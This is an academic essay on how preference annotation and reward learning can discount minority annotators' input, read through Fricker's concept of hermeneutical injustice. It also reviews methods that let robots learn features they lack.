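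Comments give some idea of what such ratings leave out. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to judge about 50 AI-generated images each, from a set of 1,000. The form covered bias, sexual content and violence, and had an optional space for comments. Annotators left 5,372 comments, many about things the categories didn't cover. They mentioned fear most often of any emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent images, but the next largest share was about images that people had marked as not harmful.

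One picture showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. Annotators ticked violence 28 times, more than any other reason. But one commenter worried that the picture would mislead anyone who saw it without its description: "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood". A system trained only on the ticks would classify the picture as violent and might avoid red paint.

Annotators also rated separately how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. They consistently gave higher ratings for others, and the size of the gap varied between demographic groups. If there had been only one question about harm, some people would presumably have answered for themselves and some for others, and the researchers would have mistaken this for a difference in values.

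The annotators did not contribute equally to these comments. A third of them wrote none, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each and so supplied at least 35% of the total. Fear and missing context also aren't obviously specific to any one community. The study is therefore good evidence that label schemes leave out concerns, but weaker evidence that they leave out particular groups.

A count of "other" answers probably understates what a form's list of categories is missing. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a very similar form, on which raters could say that an image contained other harmful content or conflicted with other values. Anyone who chose this had to type an explanation before going on, which takes longer than choosing a listed category, so paid annotators in a hurry have a reason to pick the nearest one on the list. The form did keep ignorance apart from disagreement, because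 raters who were unsure could say that they lacked the relevant cultural context.

### Reclaimed words

Some groups use words among themselves that are slurs when outsiders use them, so annotators who are asked only whether a post is harmful have to guess who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) inserted eight different slurs into 109 sentences from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each post was harmful, once assuming its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author did not.

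Five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, did badly on these posts. They did worst on posts that showed signs of coming from inside the group, where their F1 scores were at most 0.24. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most harmful posts and flags few harmless ones.) The annotators' instructions account for part of the result. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to authors from outside the group, so an annotator who followed them closely would have excused most posts by insiders regardless of her own view. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, reports that filters can also mistake features of queer language other than slurs for toxicity.

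Members of the same community judge posts differently. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, selected 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here the slur against gay men) and recruited 21 annotators from the groups these words target, six to nine for each word. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.19 and 0.33 on whether a post was derogatory, and between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report the post if its author belonged to the group.

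Most of this disagreement is between annotators who understood the categories the same way, but some of it arose because the form's categories didn't fit the posts. One b-word post was about an actual dog, and several f-word posts used the word as British slang for cigarettes. One annotator left posts blank because they also insulted groups the annotator didn't belong to. Annotators left 11.7% of the required answers blank for the b-word, compared with 0.6% for the n-word. Krippendorff's alpha ignores blanks, so the agreement scores leave out many of the posts that annotators found hardest to fit into the categories.

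The seven interviews revealed a deeper problem with the form, on which annotators had to suppose that the author was "in-group" or "out-group". One trans interviewee did not use the f-word because it seemed to belong more to gay men who are not trans, but the form treated trans authors and gay male authors alike as in-group. The interviewee also doubted whether removing a post that hurt one person was worth the harm to others who used the word for their own reasons. Annotators could not express that doubt in a yes-or-no answer about reporting the post.

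Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, a widely used Google toxicity filter whose only input is the text. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's score differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would report the post if they supposed its author was Black, and by 0.14 from the share who would report it if they supposed the author was not Black. For the f-word, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30. The author's identity is hidden context in Siththaranjan and colleagues' sense, and for at least one of these words the filter's scores are closer to the judgments people make when they suppose the author is an outsider.

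The exact figures are uncertain because each word had so few annotators. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues did not try to make them representative. Even so, the low agreement is a problem for NUTMEG, which allows only one true label per group and so would treat much of what these annotators said as spam.

### Group averages and individual annotators

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about an individual from the average of her group. White annotators may on average be more likely to call African-American English toxic, but it doesn't follow that any particular white annotator will. This matters for efforts to protect minority views by recording annotators' demographics, because knowing an annotator's group may tell you very little about her own views.

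Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 with toxicity ratings from 5,002 people in the United States. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from about 22 of their earlier ratings. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. For women, the F1 score (out of 100) was 62.23 for the basic model, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. The real groups showed no significant benefit in any comparison for any attribute.

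A model that already has a person's ratings may have little to gain from demographics, but a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics also made almost no difference on any of five tasks when the model was tested on people it had never seen. The study combined five datasets with 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety (the DICES ratings) and sentiment. The researchers trained a language model to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education.

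The demographic details did help a little with annotators whose other ratings the model had seen, mainly those with a unique combination of attributes. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. Giving the model an identification number for each person helped far more. This shows that people's ratings follow stable personal patterns, which is evidence against the idea that disagreement is mostly random error. But a stable pattern isn't always an opinion, since a spammer who always clicks "safe" is also very easy to predict from her number.

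Other studies have also failed to find group effects. Biester and others, cited in the 2023 paper, compared men's and women's annotations on four tasks and found no significant differences. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) studied dataset developers in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* They trained 38 models on 19 Bengali datasets for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Most of the datasets' developers were Muslim men from Bangladesh, and 61% of the models favoured male identities and 61% favoured Muslim ones. But the study found no significant link between the developers' backgrounds and the models' biases. With only 19 datasets and few developers outside the majority, it could easily have missed one.

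The 2025 study cites a conflicting result from a 2023 paper by Fleisig and others on how useful demographics are compared with knowing who the annotator is. The texts may also matter. Orlikowski and colleagues used general collections of comments and say they would expect demographics to help more if the texts were about the groups in question, as the ableist comments were.

Group differences can also be real and important even when they predict individuals' answers poorly. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group would call a certain message offensive. Someone guessing an annotator's answer will be right half the time without knowing her group and 60% of the time if they know it. Group membership accounts for only 4% of the variation in the answers. Yet a majority of a five-person panel will call the message offensive 68% of the time if the panel comes from the first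 group, and only 32% of the time if it comes from the second, so recruiting from one group instead of the other can reverse the label.

The studies are therefore strong evidence against predicting a missing person's answer from her age, gender, race and education, or asking a language model to play her, but they don't show that a project can safely recruit everyone from one group. They tested attributes that surveys usually record, and none of those in the 2025 study would identify a person who can't use stairs. NUTMEG's mixed results on real data are consistent with these findings, since its groups came from the same four attributes.

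### Who is not in the pool

If demographics can't fill in for absent people, it matters who is absent. In the sample of 5,002 annotators, 23 described themselves as non-binary. With five annotators drawn at random for each comment, about 98% of comments would have no non-binary annotator. Results for such a small group are also unreliable. F1 scores for non-binary annotators varied by six or seven points between runs, compared with about half a point for men.

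Recruitment plans exclude some people before anyone volunteers. Wang and colleagues balanced their pool across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, which is more than most projects attempt, but their plan included only men and women. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the larger part of DICES, describes its 173 raters as balanced between men and women and between the United States and India. This improves on an American pool but leaves out every other country.

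The materials used to build a dataset can also exclude people. Dorn and colleagues tried to include insults aimed at non-binary people and at people assigned female at birth, but dropped most of these phrases because they did not fit the grammar of their sentences. As a result, a dataset built to represent gender-queer speech contains few examples of some of the abuse that gender-queer people receive.

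Others drop out along the way. Chance and colleagues received 54 applications but only 21 completed sets of annotations, a loss of 61%. Annotators had to read slurs against their own community for a $45 gift card, and the people who found this most painful may well have been among those who left. Participants in the focus groups on disability received $450 for about three hours and had sign-language interpreters and translators, but only one was non-verbal and only two were deaf. An ordinary annotation website is unlikely to recruit more people from these groups.

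Research on missing groups also leaves people out. All the disabled people in the study of ableist comments lived in the United States and reported native fluency in English, but Phutane and colleagues cite a figure that 80% of the world's disabled people live in low-income settings. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha observe that most research on online ableism concerns Western audiences and models, and they focus on India instead.

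*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* states that current preference datasets, which shape chatbots, mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people. The claim is based on earlier surveys of published work, which can cover only what developers make public.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys about three years of public documents on six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. For each family, Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators and whether it tried to match particular demographics. The companies mostly explained what annotators had to do, such as comparing two answers. They disclosed little about how they chose and trained annotators, how annotators' backgrounds might have affected the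 data, which prompts they selected, or which data they filtered out. Chalkidis is especially critical of recent documents, which often don't disclose how the company collected human feedback.

The survey predates the current models, and a company may know more about its annotators than it publishes. But without details about the annotators, an outsider who finds that a chatbot serves some group badly can't tell whether the company never asked people in that group, let other annotators outvote them, or deleted their answers.

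## When discounting people's input is a hermeneutical injustice

A value learner can ignore somebody without wronging her, as when a robot treats its owner's slip of the hand as noise. Even a serious loss can be bad luck rather than injustice. *Hermeneutical injustice* (Romdenh-Romluc, 2016) repeats Fricker's example of a person whose illness medicine has not yet identified. Her friends do not realise that she is ill, and no doctor can treat her. She suffers because nobody has the concept of her disease, but Fricker does not call this an injustice, since no unfair distribution of power explains why they lack it. On Fricker's account, anyone who accuses a value learner of hermeneutical injustice therefore has to show that an unfair distribution of power explains the missing concept, as well as that someone suffers for it.

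### Fricker's conditions

Clanchy condenses Fricker's account into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A person has an interest in making something about herself intelligible to someone. (That someone can be herself.)
2. A gap in the shared concepts hinders her attempt, and her interest goes unmet.
3. The gap results from the hermeneutical marginalisation of some group.
4. She belongs to that group.

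Wood needed the official to understand because her benefits depended on it. Fricker attributes the gap to men's dominance of journalism, politics, academia and law, the professions that do most to create and spread shared ideas. People try hardest to understand what it benefits them to understand, and men stood to gain little from a name for the professor's behaviour. On this explanation, the gap could arise without anyone suppressing the idea.

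Beverley, in *Speak No Evil*, reads Fricker as also requiring that the person try to make her experience intelligible. Beverley compares the person to salt, marginalisation to water, and the injustice to dissolving. In one of Beverley's invented cases, Sally's husband abuses her, and she copes by never thinking about it. Beverley considers her marginalised but not a victim of hermeneutical injustice, because she makes no attempt to understand what is happening to her.

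By this standard, people who never joined an annotator pool are at most marginalised. That may change when one of them asks the finished chatbot for directions, gets a route full of stairs, and tries to explain the problem. An annotator's position is less clear. A woman who pushes a robot's arm down is trying to communicate something, whereas an annotator who clicks on answer B may only be doing her job. But if she chose B because A would have been useless to her, the project gave her no other way to say so.

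### People who have the concept, and people who refuse it

In Fricker's telling of Wood's case, nobody had the concept. José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson objected that marginalised groups often understand their own experiences very well, and that Fricker's account seemed to leave them out. In *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Goetze (2018) argues that it can include them, because the shared concepts are only those that nearly everyone can use, and one group may have a concept that isn't shared. Goetze defines the basic harm as an important experience being unintelligible at a crucial moment, either to the person herself or to someone she is trying to tell. Medina adds that hearers who fail to understand also miss out on knowledge, but are not the ones wronged.

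Goetze then sorts cases by who has the concept. Two of the examples are imagined continuations of the story of Wendy Sanford, a conservative American who blamed herself for the depression she had after giving birth.

| Goetze's name | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Wood before the group met, on Fricker's account |
| Isolation | Only the person | The last member of a culture, whose neighbours cannot follow what hunting means to him |
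| Separation | A group she doesn't belong to | Sanford, before a friend took her to a feminist meeting where she learned about postpartum depression |
| Ghettoisation | She and her own group | Black migrants to post-war Britain, who saw themselves as citizens claiming their rights |
| Exportation | She and another group, but not her own | Sanford trying to explain the idea to her husband (imagined) |
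| Obstruction | She, her group and some others | Sanford after health campaigners had spread the idea widely, facing people who still resisted it (imagined) |

The disabled people who complained of "inspiration porn" were well past effacement, because they shared a word for what the annotation form left out.

*Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022) summarises two accounts of cases where hearers could learn a concept but won't. Gaile Pohlhaus calls it wilful hermeneutical ignorance when people in dominant positions refuse to adopt the concepts that a marginalised group uses. Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice, because the hearer keeps using prejudiced concepts when more accurate ones are available, which prevents the speaker from contributing to shared understanding.

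Falbo herself argues that a hermeneutical injustice can occur even when no concept is missing. Her example is Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford University whom passers-by discovered raping an unconscious woman. Everyone involved had the concept of rape. But people tend to imagine a rapist as a creep or a stranger, and Turner fitted the image of a "golden boy", which made it harder to apply the right concept to him. Falbo concludes that supplying missing concepts won't always help, because distorting concepts can keep people from applying them. She also stresses that such images not only describe people but also assign them roles and make unfair treatment seem natural.

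Clanchy disputes the condition that the person must belong to the marginalised group. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, which Fricker herself uses as an example, a religious obsessive stalks the hero, Joe. When Joe telephones the police, the officer asks whether the man has hurt him, threatened him or his property, or tried to blackmail him. Joe has to answer no each time, and the officer tells him that it isn't a police matter, but the stalker later attempts murder.

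Joe is a successful white male journalist, so it is hard to see how he is marginalised. Romdenh-Romluc considers the suggestion that his marginalisation consists in the police failing to understand him, but replies that marginalisation was supposed to explain that failure. Clanchy solves this by dropping the fourth condition. The gap that harmed Joe came from the marginalisation of a group he didn't belong to (presumably women), and Clanchy counts that as enough to make it an injustice.

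The change matters for the hospital example, in which some people chose the slower route because someone they travel with cannot manage stairs. A man who takes his mother to her appointments may not be disabled himself. But if the route planner lacks a feature for lifts because disabled people had too little part in designing it, Clanchy's version, unlike Fricker's, can count him among the people wronged by the omission.

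### Gaps, distortions and refusals in a value learner

These philosophers wrote about misunderstandings between people. Applying their distinctions to value learners is a new argument, and each comparison is only partly right.

When a value learner discards input because it cannot represent the concern behind it, the result resembles a hermeneutical gap. The travel assistant had no feature for rest, so it attributed Bea's choices to chance, much as the official could do nothing with "personal" reasons. An obvious difference is that the gap is only in the assistant's hypothesis space, since everybody knows what rest is. But Fricker allows for very local gaps. Goetze notes that Fricker calls Joe's case minimal because he could have explained himself to members of almost any social group, and failed only with the people he most needed to reach. Someone whose transport or medical care depends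 on a value learner is in a similar position.

Whether such a gap is unjust depends on why the feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues left features out of their robot to see how it would respond, not because anyone was marginalised. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl give a reason to think that marginalisation often does play a part. Under-represented groups have less influence on what a system learns statistically from data, which Milano and Prunkl regard as a form of hermeneutical marginalisation. Their view avoids the circularity that Romdenh-Romluc found in Joe's case, because we can measure how much a group contributed to the data without first asking whether the system understands that group.

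Misreading people's input resembles distortion, because an available concept takes the place of the right one. The assistant, for example, interpreted Cleo's wish for rest as a wish to save money. As in Falbo's example, adding the right concept may not be enough. A reward model could represent lifts well and still attribute people's choices to a dislike of changing trains.

But Falbo means concepts that help keep people subordinate, and cheapness isn't one. A closer parallel would be a reward model that had learned to score stories about disabled people being rescued as uplifting. If a wheelchair user kept choosing the story without a rescue, the model might fit his choices as a preference for shorter stories and keep rewarding the portrayal he objected to.

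Keeping a feature list after people have explained what it lacks resembles refusal by the people who maintain the software. A company that has never heard of the 33 criteria suggested in the focus groups on disability has an incomplete form, but one that has read them and still asks only about toxicity, hate and insults, without considering whether the other criteria have merit, is doing something closer to what Pohlhaus and Dotson describe. It need not adopt all 33. Goetze says that a good listener tries to understand an unfamiliar interpretation before criticising it, but does not have to accept it.

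Competence scores are a less clear case of hermeneutical injustice. A low score reduces the credibility of everything an annotator reports, which sounds more like testimonial injustice. But Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, and the formulas measure agreement without any information about who the annotators are. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) describes a closer match, Martin Miragoli's "epistemic conformism", which means treating only statistically dominant information as relevant, simply because it is dominant. Miragoli applies the idea to search engines that steer people away from unusual lines of inquiry, but a filter that removes annotators for disagreeing with the majority follows the same principle.

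### Four people with the same low score

Suppose the travel assistant's developers pay people to choose between plans. Four of them, like Bea, each take the faster plan five times out of ten and the cheaper plan the other five. The assistant assigns a 99% probability to each of them choosing at random.

A woman who can't climb stairs always picks the plan with lifts. She has a strong interest in getting this across and is trying to, but the assistant has no feature for it. Whether this is a hermeneutical injustice then depends on why the feature is missing. A rough test is whether it would probably exist if disabled people had had a fair part in the design. If the developers consulted no disabled people and never thought about stairs, it very likely would. If they wanted to include lifts but the railway had no records of them, the immediate cause is missing data, though we would still want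 to know why the railway never thought lifts worth recording.

A disabled person can lose out even when the learner has the right feature. In the robot arm calculation, someone with a tremor could get a low β for an ordinary wish because she wastes effort in expressing it. Milano and Prunkl describe Medina's distinction between hermeneutical injustices that arise because a word is missing and those that arise because listeners find a person's manner of expression unintelligible. The person with the tremor faces the second kind, so adding more features to the robot would not help her.

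The next person is a railway enthusiast who always picks the plan with the oldest trains. The assistant fails him in the same way, but he loses little, and as Romdenh-Romluc explains, Fricker's account excludes minor annoyances. There is also no reason to think that unfair exclusion explains the missing feature, since people who love trains are probably not rare among those who write railway software. Still, an outsider should be careful about calling something a hobby. In Goetze's example, the last member of a vanished culture finds spiritual significance in hunting, which his neighbours might well see as only an odd pastime.

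Someone else picks whichever plan puts him on the same train as his former partner, whom he is following. Fricker's conditions for hermeneutical injustice do not clearly rule out people with harmful aims. Romdenh-Romluc gives the example of men who take part in badger-baiting and dog-fighting. They are typically working class, so they face barriers to careers in law and journalism. They regard their sport as a tradition, but under the shared concepts of British society it is barbaric, and they risk prison. On Fricker's account they suffer a hermeneutical injustice, which Romdenh-Romluc finds deeply counterintuitive. She makes the same argument about the English Defence League, an anti-Islam street movement that calls itself a human rights organisation.

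She traces the problem to two separate ideas, that the powerful shouldn't impose their concepts on everyone else and that certain concepts ought to be in general use. She rejects adding a condition that the missing concept ought to be in general use, because Joe, who isn't marginalised, would still not qualify. But Clanchy's revision removes that obstacle, so the two proposals may work better together than either does alone. On the combined account, a person suffers a hermeneutical injustice if they need a concept that ought to be in general use but isn't, because some group has been marginalised.

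Somebody then has to judge which concerns deserve a place. Romdenh-Romluc admits she makes such judgments as an academic, with more power over shared concepts than the people she is judging. The stalker is an easy case, but fox-hunting, whose defenders also said the majority didn't understand them, is harder.

The assistant still needs to be able to represent the stalker's aim if it is to deliberately refuse to help him. Otherwise, if his former partner usually takes fast trains, the assistant will misread him as it misread Cleo, decide that he values speed, and help him follow her. A learner that could represent his aim might be able to refuse, since it can understand an aim without serving it.

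The fourth person tosses a coin for every choice and collects the money. Discounting his input is what β is for, and it does him no hermeneutical injustice because he isn't trying to make anything intelligible.

The assistant has the same evidence about all four. They differ in why they chose as they did, what they stood to lose, and who decided on the features, but none of that is in the ten choices. A low β or a low competence score therefore can neither establish nor rule out that an injustice has occurred.

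### Objections

Hermeneutical injustice doesn't depend on a hearer's state of mind in the way that testimonial injustice does, so it may still make sense to complain that a robot fails to understand one person in particular, even if it doesn't understand anybody. Joe's police officer was following a list of questions, and Joe would have been just as badly off if a recorded menu had asked them. Mollema denies that AI systems have genuine comprehension but grants them a limited sort of epistemic agency, because they process information in order to produce knowledge. We may not need to settle whether they have either.

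The objection has more force when little is at stake beyond the result. A woman who pushes a robot's arm down wants the cup lower, and may not care whether anything understands her. If the robot serves disabled people badly, "discriminatory design" already describes the problem. The idea of hermeneutical injustice adds an explanation of why the problem is so hard to report. If her corrections reach the developers at all, they appear as a record of random pushing.

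Discounting people's input can be a hermeneutical injustice even if nobody intended it, because Fricker's account doesn't require bad intentions. Whitaker (2024), in *Technological bias, illusory impartiality, and the injustice of hermeneutical obstruction*, argues that algorithms are not impartial, since bias runs through every part of technology. People are encouraged to think otherwise because no human makes a choice in each case an algorithm handles. Beverley notes that Fricker treats hermeneutical injustice as structural and often without perpetrators, but argues that Fricker's theory still has room for responsibility, and that some people bear a good deal of it. For a value learner, the obvious candidates are the people who can change the feature list, though they may be blameless until someone tells them what the list lacks.

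Good intentions may not be enough to fix the problem either. Goetze reports that Elizabeth Anderson compares individual virtue as a response to structural injustice with private charity as a response to mass poverty. She would rather redesign the institutions. An engineer who listens carefully to one user helps that user, but the next one will still face the same form.

Hermeneutical injustice doesn't always involve confusion about oneself. If it did, the concept wouldn't fit the woman who can't climb stairs, or probably most people whose input value learners discard, because they understand themselves perfectly well. Goetze's definition covers failures to make others understand, and so does Fricker's own wording in places. Romdenh-Romluc reports that Mason thinks even Wood understood what the professor had done and couldn't get the people in power to see it. If Mason is right, the best-known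 example in the literature resembles the value learner's case more closely than it does in Fricker's telling.

Being understood does not entitle people to get their way, which limits what an accusation of hermeneutical injustice can achieve. Suppose everyone involved in the hospital example knew that a fifth of people needed lifts, and the developers still decided to give the fastest route by default. The people who needed lifts could complain that the decision was unfair, but no longer that nobody had understood them.

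Reward models rarely work like that, however. The record in the hospital example contains 20 choices of B and nothing about stairs, so the majority outvotes the minority before anyone has learned what the disagreement is about. Because people are often overruled in reward models without first being understood, the line between outvoting and discounting is less sharp in practice than in theory.

A more demanding standard avoids the question of causes. *From Efficiency to Equity* (2024) argues that a preference-learning system should represent every participant's preferences equally well, regardless of group. Its advantage is that researchers could measure it. It would also protect the railway enthusiast and perhaps the stalker, so its idea of fair representation is much broader than Fricker's concept.

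### What the annotators are there to do

Whether an annotator has grounds to complain about being ignored also depends on her role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers don't have time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Coyne finds all three roles in published work, usually without explicit defence.

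OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. If an annotator's job is to apply the researchers' preferences, one who marks the route with lifts as better when the guidelines favour speed is doing the job badly, and the researchers don't wrong her by overruling her. Coyne calls worries about an unrepresentative pool of annotators "simply misplaced" in this case.

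That answers the question for annotators but not for users. If the designers never thought about stairs, annotators who imitate them will reproduce the omission in the reward model. People who can't climb stairs will bear the consequences, so any injustice is to those users. Coyne points out that extension leaves responsibility with the developers, so they can't defend themselves by saying that the annotators made the decision.

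When annotators provide evidence about facts, such as whether a route is usable in a wheelchair, only a few people may be well placed to know. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position can give her knowledge that others lack, to argue that variety among these annotators matters more than matching the population. Excluding a group from these judgments can be an epistemic injustice, and it also deprives the system of information. Coyne accepts agreement between annotators as a check on factual questions, because it suggests that they are converging on something real. But they could equally agree because most of them have never used a wheelchair, so the check seems least reliable for the questions where variety matters most.

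When a project is measuring a community's views and a fifth of people find a message offensive, that fifth is part of what it is trying to measure. Coyne says that agreement checks are out of place here, and that the reward model should receive the percentage instead of a yes or no. A project that filters out the fifth misreports the community's views. This can harm the group it leaves out even if everyone in the project understands exactly why those people objected.

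The verdict changes most if annotators have authority. Coyne compares a randomly chosen, representative group of annotators to a "mini-legislature". An annotator's vote then counts because of whom she represents, whether or not she is right or can explain herself. Under this model the railway enthusiast has a real complaint if the developers drop him for having unusual tastes, though the complaint is political and has little to do with missing concepts. The stalker gains less, because Coyne limits the annotators' authority to reasonable views. Even the spammer becomes harder to dismiss, since legislators who vote carelessly keep their votes. A project could reasonably make paying attention a condition of serving, but it should say so beforehand and test for it by something other than agreement.

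Majority rule is a normal way for a legislature to decide. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept defeat when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. A competence score weakens that reason, because being outvoted on some messages makes an annotator's labels count for less on the rest, including those where she might have been in the majority.

Some of the worst failures come from mixing the models. A company might recruit a diverse pool to learn what the public thinks, then remove everyone who disagrees with its staff. Coyne calls this self-defeat, and warns that a company could also present its annotators as independent judges while keeping control of the outcome, so that it appears to share responsibility it still holds. Coyne proposes splitting annotation by subject. Designers would set the system's tone, annotators would provide evidence about medical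 dosages and offensive language, and a representative group would have authority over how the system handles political controversy.

### Earlier applications to AI

Other researchers have applied Fricker's concept to AI, mostly to what systems show people and less often to how they treat people's input. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) identify several kinds of epistemic injustice in generative AI. As Mollema describes their work, one kind occurs when a model misrepresents a marginalised group because its training data lack the relevant cultural knowledge. Another occurs when a model gives people unequal access to information. In their example, GPT reported different death tolls for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when asked in Arabic and in Hebrew. These cases show that the concept describes recognisable failures in real systems, but not which step of training produced them.

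Milano and Prunkl look at profiling, in which software predicts each person's interests or needs and decides what to show her. They argue that this leads to epistemic fragmentation, where people can't see what others in their position are experiencing. If a website shows a woman only advertisements for badly paid jobs, she can't easily find out that it shows men something else. Wood's group found its term because women met and compared their stories. Milano and Prunkl think personalised systems make such comparisons harder, and so make it harder for anyone to form a new concept, spread it or apply it to her own case.

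Their argument is philosophical and not based on measurements, but it applies easily to value learners. Each of the 20 people who needed lifts would see a route planner that doesn't account for that need, and might conclude that they were using it wrongly. Annotators who work alone at home would find it just as hard to discover that others keep losing points for the same answers.

Mollema classifies these and other proposals and adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which AI systems gradually displace a culture's own ways of making sense of things. One example uses concepts of the Akan people of West Africa, such as *okra* (what gives life to the body). In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four general questions, including what gives life to the body, and reports that such questions don't produce answers in Akan terms. This shows which ideas ChatGPT used by default when nothing in the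 question pointed to Akan culture. Evidence that anyone is losing a concept would have to come from studying Akan speakers over time.

The application closest to reward models is a bachelor's thesis, *Unheard and Misunderstood*, in which Mockaitytė (2025) examines how each stage of RLHF could disadvantage adults with ADHD. She points out that Kay and colleagues identify cases without saying which training methods cause them, and she tries to identify those methods. At the feedback stage, small pools of annotators may include few people with ADHD, and annotators who must choose between two answers can't reject both. At the reward-modelling stage, penalties for particular words could suppress terms that a community uses about itself. When developers then train the chatbot to maximise reward, its answers may become uniform. Mockaitytė suggests that if most people like concise answers, the wordier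 style that research associates with ADHD will disappear.

The thesis reviews published literature, and Mockaitytė says its links between RLHF and hermeneutical injustice are interpretations, not empirical findings. Her evidence is mixed. She cites one study in which adults with ADHD used more words to tell a story, and another in which their attention faded faster. People who talk at length don't necessarily want long answers, and someone who loses focus quickly might prefer the concise one. To find out, researchers would have to ask people with ADHD to compare answers and explain their choices, then check whether a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons predicts theirs less well. Even if it did, a missing concept would be only one possible explanation.

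## Ways to let a learner acquire concepts it lacks

When a robot cannot explain a person's push with the features it has, it can learn a new feature instead of ignoring the push. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) use low situational confidence, β, as the signal to do this. When β falls below a threshold, the robot sets the correction aside and asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

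### Teaching a robot a new feature by hand

A person can teach a robot a concept it lacks with what Bobu and colleagues call feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, she puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the concern is strongest, and moves the hand away until she is comfortable with the distance. She does this about ten times, in different directions and from different heights.

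A small neural network then learns to give every state of the arm a value between 0 and 1. The earlier of any two states on a trace should have the higher value, and the network learns from these pairs by the Bradley–Terry rule. It also learns to give similar values to the starts of all the traces, and likewise to the ends. In one set of experiments, traces averaged 39 states, or 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs, so ten traces supply more than 7,000 training examples.

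The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates the weights using the push it could not explain before. This directly remedies discarding, because the robot now learns from the original correction.

In a user study, 12 people each gave ten traces for each of three features in a simulator. The features learned from these traces had much smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and were not significantly worse than features taught by experts (p = 0.0964). Combined with an expert's corrections, they also led to more accurate rewards than a standard method that learned from an expert's full demonstrations on a real robot.

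All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home would have to work that out herself. Bobu and colleagues think it is fair to assume she knows what she was trying to correct, but they concede she might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

The network can also build a feature only from what the robot records, in this case the positions of joints and objects and the angle of the robot's hand. If she cares about how hot the coffee is, no number of traces will help. Training on positions and angles together worked badly because of accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave the network one or the other. Someone therefore had to know beforehand whether the missing feature depended on positions or angles.

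The trigger has the weakness of every method that relies on β. Cleo, whose wish for rest looked like a wish for cheapness, would never get the request, because the learner was confident about her. A person with a tremor might be asked to make ten careful movements to teach the robot a feature it already had.

### Explaining in ordinary language

Later methods use language models to suggest the missing feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the robot plans its best path under its current features and compares it with the person's demonstration. A language model takes both paths and a description of the task, suggests the feature most likely to explain the difference, and writes code to measure it. The robot then relearns its weights, and the process repeats until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

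This process starts when the robot's behaviour doesn't match the person's, so it can catch some misreadings that a test of β would miss. Suppose a robot wrongly believes that a person cares about the laptop. If someone moves the laptop and she demonstrates the task again, her path will differ from the robot's. In the simulated experiments, though, the test for whether two paths were close enough used the true features, which only the researchers knew. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge this. The language model also picks a likely reason for the difference, which may be wrong for someone whose reason is unusual, and the robot would then gain a new feature but still misread her.

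A person could tell the learner about a concept it lacks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, in which a person watches the robot's planned path and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features cover the correction and adds one if they don't. It may then broaden a feature, here from laptops to all electronics, and remove any that no longer seem relevant. FLEX still requires demonstrations to set the features' weights.

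Across seven simulated scenarios in a grid world, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The method of Peng and colleagues, which only adds features, scored between 0.59 and 1.00. In a user study, 12 people rated FLEX significantly higher than both rival methods for understanding what they meant.

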